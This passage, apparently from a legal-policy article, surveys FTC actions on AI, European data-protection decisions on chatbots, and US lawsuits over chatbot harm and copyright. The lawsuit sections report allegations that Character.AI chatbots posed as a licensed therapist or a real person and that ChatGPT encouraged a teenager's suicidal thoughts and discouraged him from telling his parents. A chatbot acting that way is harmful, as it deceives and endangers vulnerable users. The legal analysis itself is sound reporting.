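Rytr sells a generative AI writing service that could write customer reviews, among other things. On 25 September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement. The complaint alleged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, a theory under which a business can be liable for supplying others with tools for deception. The FTC also called the service unfair because it could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. According to company records, some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews.

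Rytr agreed not to offer any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews or testimonials, but it could keep offering its AI for other kinds of writing. The Commission approved the final order on 16 December 2024, a month before the change of president.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had dissented both times. Ferguson thought the majority's reasoning would also apply to companies that make pencils, printers or word processors, because someone might use their products to create a false advertisement. He said treating an AI tool as illegal because of possible fraud risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

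President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025 and dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, including Slaughter, in March. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the Commission, now reduced to Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, which had lasted a year and six days.

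In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission adopted much of the reasoning of the dissents. It identified three situations in which courts or the agency had accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers. The 2024 complaint did not allege that Rytr had created any.
- The product is deceptive by nature. Rytr's service had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit.
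- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint mentioned heavy users but did not allege that Rytr knew they were deceiving anyone, or even that they had published the reviews.

The Commission rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had not shown that the service was likely to injure consumers, or that any injury would outweigh the benefits of helping people write. It also found that the 2024 majority had contradicted its own description of the product by asserting that the service had little or no legitimate use.

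The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a real gap, since the FTC had accused Rytr of helping to deceive consumers without identifying one who had read a review. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil maker doesn't advertise pencils for writing reviews and has no records showing that one customer has written thousands. Few people have used that many products, so a better complaint might have argued that Rytr had reason to suspect its heaviest users. The Commission left open whether such a complaint would succeed.

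It also left open when a valid order would place an undue burden on innovation. It found the burden undue because Rytr had broken no law, and this reasoning doesn't apply to a company that has. Everalbum had allegedly misled its users, and Rite Aid's customers had allegedly faced actual searches and accusations, so an official who wanted to cancel those orders would need a different argument.

Deacon would let an agency change course like this if it gave its reasons, and the FTC gave them in six pages. But nobody with a right to take part in the proceeding wanted to defend the old order. The Commission would normally have had to give Rytr notice and 30 days to respond, but Rytr waived this requirement and consented to the change. One Commission majority's settlement with Rytr ended when a later majority reached a different agreement with the company, and no court considered the theory at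 either stage.

The deletion orders are harder to undo in this way. Judges entered the orders against WW, Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid, so the FTC would have to ask a court to change them. The FTC could set aside the Everalbum order on its own, but that would not bring back a model the company had already destroyed. It can, however, stop asking for deletion in new cases without overruling anything.

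### OkCupid, Match and Clarifai

In March 2026 the FTC settled a case that resembled Everalbum's. In 2014 Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, had asked the dating service OkCupid for data. OkCupid's founders, who were investors in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million users' photographs, with location and demographic information, and placed no restrictions on their use. According to *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, the FTC alleged that OkCupid had "no business relationship" with Clarifai and that OkCupid's privacy policy did not permit the transfer.

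OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas settled with the FTC by agreeing not to misrepresent how they handle personal data. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that the settlement required neither payment nor deletion of data. OkCupid had not trained the facial-recognition models, so an order to delete its own models would have achieved little. But the FTC could have copied the Rite Aid settlement and made OkCupid instruct Clarifai to delete the photographs and anything derived from them. It had required similar instructions to third parties in two 2024 settlements, only one of which covered models.

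On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options were still available and a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". He described the settlement as law enforcement and said the FTC did not want to use settlements to regulate privacy proactively. That comes close to rejecting the role Solove and Hartzog had given to consent orders, though other companies can still read the orders for guidance.

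Clarifai then deleted the photographs anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models it had trained on the data. A reader could easily mistake this for a result of the FTC's order.

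The *Federal Trade Commission's Complaint* names only Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, the company that operates OkCupid, as defendants. The same two companies are the defendants in the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, which they and the FTC jointly asked a Texas federal court to approve. Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

The settlement therefore did not order Clarifai to delete anything. Clarifai may still have acted under pressure, since a company that sends a certificate to a regulator may be responding to a request or trying to avoid a case of its own. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should not have settled for less. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether other products derived from them are still in use.

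### After the reversal

The FTC still brings AI cases, mostly over false advertising. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a survey from August, describes settlements and proposed orders that include payments, limits on companies' claims, and bans on selling business opportunities, but no deletion of models. In one case, according to *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate, while its own tests on non-academic text had found 53.2% accuracy. The FTC required Workado to stop making unsupported claims.

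Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the Rytr reversal in the same speech as "correcting course", nearly the words Chopra had used for the Everalbum order five years earlier. A later majority could change course again, so a company that expects its models to stay in use for several years may still have reason to keep records of its training data.

Authorities other than the FTC have also taken up model deletion. Lee describes a 2022 lawsuit in which Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy algorithms trained on people's faces, although the settlement did not include this. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said, in an opinion requested by Ireland's regulator, that national authorities might in some circumstances order a company to erase an AI model. The next month South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model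 that estimated whether customers would run short of money. KakaoPay and Apple Pay had transferred the personal information of about 40 million people to Alipay without proper consent. These regulators act under their own privacy laws, so the FTC's change of policy doesn't affect their powers. It is hard to say how much the FTC's example influenced them.

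## Data-protection decisions on chatbots

European data-protection regulators can apply more detailed rules than the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The GDPR sets out what an organisation must do before and while it uses personal data, though it doesn't mention chatbots. Four of these duties come up repeatedly in chatbot cases.

A company must choose a legal basis for using personal data before it starts. The options include the person's consent, a contract with that person and legitimate interests. The company must also explain clearly what it does with the data and why. It has to protect children, although no article of the GDPR requires chatbot companies to check their users' ages. Italy's regulator derived the duty to check ages from two broader articles on safeguards and product design. A company may use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, sexual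 orientation or religion, only in a few situations, for example if the person has explicitly consented.

### Which regulator may act

When a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, its lead authority handles the case. For many large technology companies, this is the Irish regulator. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other regulators concerned can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. In 2021 the EDPB required the Irish regulator to raise a planned fine on WhatsApp, and the final fine was €225 million.

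A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, meaning no single main regulator. As PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, points out, it may have to deal with the regulators of all 30 countries in the European Economic Area. Opening a real office in one of those countries gives it a lead authority. The other regulators can still handle purely local matters, take urgent temporary measures, or act if the lead authority declines a case.

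OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Italy's regulator, the Garante, was free to act against it.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The Garante's eventual decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), traces the case to press reports about the bug.

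The next day, in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, Wery (2023) criticised the order as rushed and poorly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions about AI and the GDPR. An emergency order may have to be short, but its brevity makes it a poor guide for other companies.

On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and told OpenAI what to change. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), which concerns another chatbot, notes that OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training and had to choose consent or legitimate interests instead. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

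ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the ban. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy and an existing opt-out form easier to find, and to add a form for people in the EU to refuse the use of their personal data for training. It also introduced an age check.

People disagreed about how much this achieved. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes concrete changes that a regulator forced to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Dewitte, in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, dismisses the age checks as "window dressing" and points out that an opt-out form did not provide a legal basis for the data OpenAI had already used. Both assessments are reasonable. The changes gave people more information and more choice about future training, but OpenAI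 did not have to alter the models it had already trained.

The investigation continued for another year and a half. The Garante began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante continued its case and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published that December.

The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before training, had explained too little in its privacy policy and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run the media campaign. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

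OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

The day after the ruling, the Cross-Border Data Forum published a comment saying that the court had overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, though it acknowledged that the reasons were not yet available. The full reasoning, made public on 28 May, showed that this was wrong. The judge, Damiana Colla, had upheld OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and had not examined the other nine.

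### The court's answer on jurisdiction

The GDPR does not explicitly cover what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion requested by the French and Swedish regulators. According to that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made its final decision. Ireland became OpenAI's lead authority nine months before the Garante made its decision, so the Garante should have handed over the case.

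The Garante had sent Ireland the files on infringements that it thought were continuing and kept those that it regarded as finished. It argued that the 2019 opinion concerned only continuing infringements, because the EDPB had written that the issue arose "mainly" with these. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She thought the EDPB had used the word simply because a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one.

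Her main concern was legal certainty, because it can be hard to say when an infringement ends. If a company trains a model without a legal basis, the infringement might end with the training or last as long as the company uses the model. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the infringement to find out whether the regulator had the power to punish it. Two regulators could also end up with different parts of the same case, as had happened here. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish.

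The judge added that other national regulators had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. She made each side pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

### A possible gap in enforcement

The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that the Irish regulator can do this. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI had none anywhere in the EU when ChatGPT launched.

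The data breach is their clearest example. A company normally has 72 hours to report a breach, so OpenAI's deadline was about 23 March 2023. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March. Perhaps nobody can punish the failure to report if Italy no longer can and Ireland can't act on a failure that was complete before the subsidiary existed.

Christakis and Monga also complain that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it. This is a little unfair, since the judge discussed the distinction at some length and gave several reasons for rejecting it. But she didn't explain how Ireland would acquire power over what OpenAI had done before February 2024. The EDPB had chosen the date of the final decision partly to reduce the risk that no regulator would consider itself responsible, but the court's reading may have led to that outcome.

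The May 2024 report of an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT gives some support to the Garante's view. In a footnote, the taskforce wrote that regulators should transfer cases about continuing infringements to the lead authority. It did not say whether they should do the same with cases about infringements that had ended.

The ruling could matter for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. About a dozen European regulators are investigating it. Christakis and Monga imagine that DeepSeek opens an office in one EU country and gets it recognised a month before one of these regulators imposes a fine. Under the court's reasoning, that fine would be invalid, and the other regulators would have to give up their cases too.

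A later article by PPC Land (2026) calls this a "playbook" for foreign companies. Following it would take time, because an establishment has to carry on real activity, and nearly a year passed between the incorporation of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and its recognition. The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up the subsidiary when it did. Still, the ruling gives national regulators a reason to hurry their decisions before a company moves, and hurrying may not improve those decisions.

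The court annulled only the November 2024 decision. The GDPR still allows any national regulator to take urgent temporary measures, so the Garante could in principle issue another emergency ban like the one in 2023, even against a company whose lead authority is in another member state.

The Garante could appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest civil court. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), a timeline of the case, listed no appeal as of 21 November 2026, but it may be incomplete. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to answer the jurisdiction question, and its interpretation would bind courts in every member state.

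No European court has decided whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. A Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in the same month, but it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, so other advertisers could learn from the ruling. AI developers can't learn much about training from the Court of Rome's decision. Canadian regulators examined ChatGPT's early use of data and found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected the data without valid consent, but they were applying Canadian law.

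### Replika

According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the OpenAI fine was the only final decision any European regulator had published on ChatGPT's launch period, although regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. The Garante also fined the company behind another generative AI product, although commentators sometimes describe the OpenAI fine as the only one in Europe over generative AI. The Court of Rome's judgment did not concern the other company's fine.

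In February 2023, nearly two months before it banned ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, a chatbot that users can treat as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. On 10 April 2025, it fined Replika's American developer, Luka, €5 million. The EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the case, reports that when Replika was blocked, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka had said that Replika was not for minors but had not checked users' ages. It later added an age check, but the Garante still considered it deficient and ordered the company to comply.

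The Garante left to a separate investigation the question of which legal bases would cover Replika's AI system from development to use. This is probably the question other developers most want answered. They could learn from the fine that they need to identify a legal basis, but not which one would be good enough.

The EDPB's summary lists the final decision as April 2025 and records no court challenge. "Final" here means that the regulator had finished, so Luka may have appealed or paid later. The summary also classes this as a national case and mentions no lead authority. The Court of Rome's reasoning would threaten the fine only if Luka had acquired an EU establishment before the Garante decided.

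Dewitte reports that Luka first responded to the block by disabling erotic role-play with the chatbot, then restored the feature for paying customers.

### Training on conversations in Belgium

Belgium's regulator more directly addressed what a company may do with what people tell its chatbot. On 17 November 2026, it published a decision about an app for making personalised chatbots, after a complaint that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run the chatbots.

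The Autorité de protection des données divided users' conversations into ordinary and sensitive ones (*L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). It accepted that the company could train its model on ordinary conversations under legitimate interests, because the company needed to do so to make the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, users could reasonably expect it, and there were several safeguards. For sensitive conversations, the company needed explicit consent, which it did not have.

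The regulator also found that the company had not told users enough about either kind of data, though it had updated its privacy policy on ordinary conversations during the case. The regulator issued a reprimand but no fine. The company has four months to correct its use of sensitive conversations and its explanation of that use. After that, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of these two breaches it has not corrected. The parties had 30 days to appeal, so they could still challenge the decision in early December.

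The distinction could be hard to apply. Someone who tells a chatbot that she will miss a party because of chemotherapy has disclosed health data in an otherwise ordinary conversation, and the regulator also counts information from which a company could infer such facts. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 23% said they sometimes shared more with a chatbot than with the person closest to them. A company could ask every user for explicit consent, or try to filter out sensitive passages before training. The regulator does not explain in its announcement how accurate such a filter would have to be.

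The regulator did not name the app or the complainants, but its description closely fits Chai, an American app that lets users create and share chatbots. Pierre Dewitte and Mieke De Ketelaere complained about Chai to the same regulator on 15 April 2023. They alleged, among other things, that Chai used conversations to refine its chatbots without mentioning this in its privacy policy. The announcement does not confirm that the app is Chai, and other apps offer similar services.

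If the app is Chai, the decision came three years and seven months after the complaint and was not quite what the complainants had asked for. Dewitte explains that they chose Chai over other companion chatbots because it left much of the safety work to independent developers and rewarded them for keeping users engaged. They hoped for a decision that would make companies assess the risks thoroughly before offering such chatbots. They also asked the regulator to investigate the scraping of public websites to train GPT-J, the language model Chai was built on.

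The regulator's announcement covers neither subject. It concerns users' conversations, and on the ordinary ones the company won.

The Belgian decision can also be reconciled with the Irish regulator's statement, 17 days later, that training on private communications breaches the GDPR. The Irish statement was about private messages that an AI agent could reach, such as messages between friends. People who write to a chatbot have more reason to expect its developer to use what they write.

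### Snap's My AI

Since leaving the EU, Britain has had its own version of the GDPR and has been outside the lead-authority system. In October 2023 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice about My AI, a chatbot it had added to its messaging app, Snapchat, earlier that year. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks before the launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have made Snap withdraw the chatbot from British users until it had properly assessed those risks.

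Snap carried out a more thorough assessment. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine or an order, and told the rest of the industry to treat the case as a warning to assess risks before releasing a product.

Companies could understand that warning easily, because the law already required them to assess risky uses of data in advance. The ICO got the assessment it wanted within months, but it issued no final notice for Snap to challenge, so no tribunal considered how detailed the original assessment should have been.

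The argument over My AI continued after the case. In October 2026 SOMI, a Dutch non-profit that is challenging Snap, noted that the company warns users that the chatbot's answers may be incorrect, harmful or misleading, and advises them not to share sensitive information. SOMI doubts that a 13-year-old who treats the chatbot as a friend will take much notice.

### General guidance from the EDPB

Developers already had general guidance on training when the Belgian regulator announced its decision. The EDPB had adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. In it, the EDPB accused no one and did not decide whether any particular company had complied.

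The opinion adds detail to the three steps of the legitimate-interests test. The EDPB (2025) says that the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative, and that developing a chatbot to help users can qualify. To judge necessity, regulators should ask whether a less intrusive method would work and look closely at how much personal data the company uses. When they weigh the company's interest against people's rights, they should consider what those people can reasonably expect and any measures that reduce the effect on them.

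National regulators have given similar advice. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, from the French regulator CNIL, includes a chatbot service to assist users among the interests a developer can presume legitimate.

A general opinion covers many kinds of AI model at once, and no company has to be the first defendant. But most of the difficulty is in applying its steps. A developer that reads about less intrusive methods still has to work out whether it could have trained its model on fewer conversations. The Belgian regulator does not mention the opinion in its announcement, but its reasoning follows the same steps and gives developers an example of a company that passed the test for one kind of data.

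EDPB opinions are not legislation, but they can matter a great deal in court. In the OpenAI case, the Tribunale di Roma described the 2019 opinion as soft law and an authoritative guide to interpretation, then annulled a €15 million fine largely because of it. A developer would be unwise to ignore the 2024 opinion just because it isn't binding.

### Products, other companies and settled law

A case may change a product without telling other companies much, and either can happen without a court settling the law.

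| Case | Effect on the product | Use to other companies | What it settled in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Clearer privacy information, an opt-out and an age check within a month | A list of practices that a regulator disliked | One first-instance ruling on jurisdiction, none on training |
| Replika | An age check, though the Garante still found it deficient | A warning to identify a legal basis and check ages | No known court ruling |
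| Belgian chatbot app | Better privacy information, and an order on sensitive conversations | A distinction between two kinds of training data | One regulator's decision, open to appeal in early December 2026 |
| Snap's My AI | A fuller risk assessment; the chatbot stayed available | A warning to assess risks before launch | Nothing |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | None directly | A common test for training under legitimate interests | Nothing binding, but courts may follow it |

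The effect on other companies is the hardest to measure. Cross-Border Data Forum says the 2023 investigations and the EDPB's taskforce helped push OpenAI and other large AI companies to set up in Europe, appoint data-protection officers and publish privacy policies for European users. It thinks they would have done none of this voluntarily, which seems too strong. Regulators probably sped things up, but a company with many European customers has commercial reasons to open an office there, and the lead-authority rule gives it another reason.

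An appeal in the Belgian case could produce a more authoritative ruling on training. The Market Court in Brussels, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, can refer questions about the GDPR to the EU's Court of Justice, as it did in a dispute over consent to online advertising. But the company may see little reason to appeal, since it won on ordinary conversations and an appeal could reverse that.

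## Private lawsuits over chatbot harm and training data

If the Belgian chatbot company doesn't appeal, no higher court will decide whether the regulator was right. American lawsuits against AI companies also often end before an appeals court rules. A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, so someone who sues to set a precedent normally has to keep the case going until an appeals court decides it, but either side may prefer to settle before then.

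The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, has helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. In *Policy in Action*, it calls this work strategic litigation and says such suits aim to "set precedents for how our legal system regulates AI broadly". It expects courts to answer questions about product liability, the design of AI systems and free speech under the First Amendment.

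Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, searched federal dockets and state attorneys general's websites in October 2026 and found one substantive ruling. No court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

That ruling came in a lawsuit Megan Garcia filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others.

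*Order* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when app stores still rated it suitable for children of 12, and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in romantic or sexual conversations. He also used one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. His real therapist, who didn't know about the app, attributed his problems to social media. He sent his last messages to one of the *Game of Thrones* chatbots.

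Garcia also sued Google because the startup's founders had worked there on an earlier language model, LaMDA. She alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and had later supplied the startup with computing services. In 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

The defendants had filed a motion to dismiss, so Conway had to assume that the claimant's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a legal claim. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit and that the app was not a product.

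The defendants' speech defense relied on users' right to receive what the chatbots produce. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert that right for its users, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls this ruling plainly wrong because speech means stringing words together, although he thinks a court could reasonably ask who the speaker is. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling. The ruling was a poor precedent because the words "at this stage" left Conway free to decide the opposite once she had seen evidence.

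Conway went further on product liability, which lets people sue over defective products, in some claims without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products. She treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where Garcia complained about ideas expressed in it.

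Goldman thinks this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it produces. He is partly right. A missing age check is easy to separate from a conversation, but a chatbot's claim to be a real person involves both a design choice and words. He also argued that the Constitution forbids mandatory age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. That objection weakened somewhat a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

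Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman worries that this theory would expose any developer that supplies a language model to claims over what other companies build with it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not have to consider that question. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Garcia agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet.

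A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually can't appeal right away. Character Technologies asked for permission to do so on the speech question, and FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request. FIRE warns in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the ruling could otherwise stand for years without review. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, would have bound every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

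The parties settled before any appeals court had ruled. They notified the trial court on 7 January 2026, and it closed the case, according to a magistrate judge's June order on a law firm's claim to a share of the fees (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2026).

Moen reports that Garcia dropped her suit for good on 15 October, and that the families behind three other suits, in Texas, Colorado and New York, also settled. Most of these agreements were part of a "global settlement" with many claimants, which a California probate court had approved in July. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the public docket. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to the company's trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits may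 not have been the only cause.

A family suing a company that may soon run out of money has good reason to settle, and Garcia had no obligation to keep litigating to set a precedent. But the campaign behind her case was left with only one trial judge's provisional view. A company that expects more suits can consider precedent when it decides whether to settle, as Galanter predicted repeat players would.

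The ruling may still have affected other people's decisions. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers called it "truly historic" and a "clear signal" to AI companies. Goldman, who disliked the ruling, expected claimants' lawyers to see it as encouragement to sue. Many more suits followed, though some of the families who brought them would probably have sued anyway.

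### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

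On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. The suits share the question of whether GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered through ChatGPT, was a defective product (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*).

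The latest reported step came in August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued. Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the claimants, and said he would change the team if its members couldn't work together (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Coordinating cases can lead to a more useful ruling because one judge can compare many sets of facts, as the British courts did with 21 types of insurance policy. But those insurers had agreed to take part in order to get an answer, and OpenAI has not. Coordination also makes it easier to settle many claims in one negotiation, without a ruling.

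*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more complaints over two days in October. Five were private suits. The other eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same issues.

Solow-Niederman worried that a few judges in one federal district were deciding too much, and these suits spread the decisions much more widely. The arguments are less varied, though, because the eight states share outside lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. A state doesn't need compensation in the way a bereaved family does, so it may be more willing to hold out for a ruling. But states also settle, as several did with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media.

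The speech question has also come up again in litigation over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow whose husband died in the shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). An appeal in Florida could still lead to the Eleventh Circuit ruling that *Garcia* didn't produce.

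Courts can act quickly on narrow requests. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge soon ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The same month, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a similar case continued in state court, and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", according to Courthouse News. Neither judge decided whether OpenAI was liable for any harm.

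### Copyright suits and the cost of delay

Authors and publishers began suing AI companies before bereaved families did, so their cases better show how long a ruling takes. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits by May 2026. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. By May 2026 the case's docket had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court still seemed far from a decision.

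Many of those entries concern what each side must hand over. Wilf-Townsend says that in the first months of 2026 the case moved from entry 1,082, a request to make Microsoft produce output logs from its AI assistant, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly doubled to nearly $20 billion over the first three months of that year.

Courts have combined some related suits and split others. They combined ten cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, and in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's output infringes authors' copyright (Smith, *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*). In California, a judge told a group of writers to bring separate suits against Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI (Law360, *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*).

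Wilf-Townsend argues that this delay affects who wins. While a case waits, companies invest huge sums on the assumption that they may train on copyrighted text, and a judge who could reasonably decide either way will hesitate to make that investment worthless. He tends to hope that courts will find training lawful, so the delay he criticizes helps his own side. Elsewhere, delay may discourage the use of AI. A hospital that can't tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use one.

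Copyright cases can go faster. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued in August 2024, and Judge William Alsup ruled on the main legal question ten months later. He held that training Anthropic's models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping millions of pirated copies for a permanent library was not. He left the claims over the pirated copies for trial.

Each side had lost on an issue it could have appealed. A decision by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, would have bound the judges hearing many of the other suits. Instead Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $75 billion for that many works. Few companies would risk a verdict anywhere near that size to get an appeals court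 ruling.

The case did show other developers that the source of a book matters and that using pirated copies can be very expensive. The law on training itself is less clear. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be unlawful. Neither judge's view binds other judges on that court.

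### Who holds the evidence

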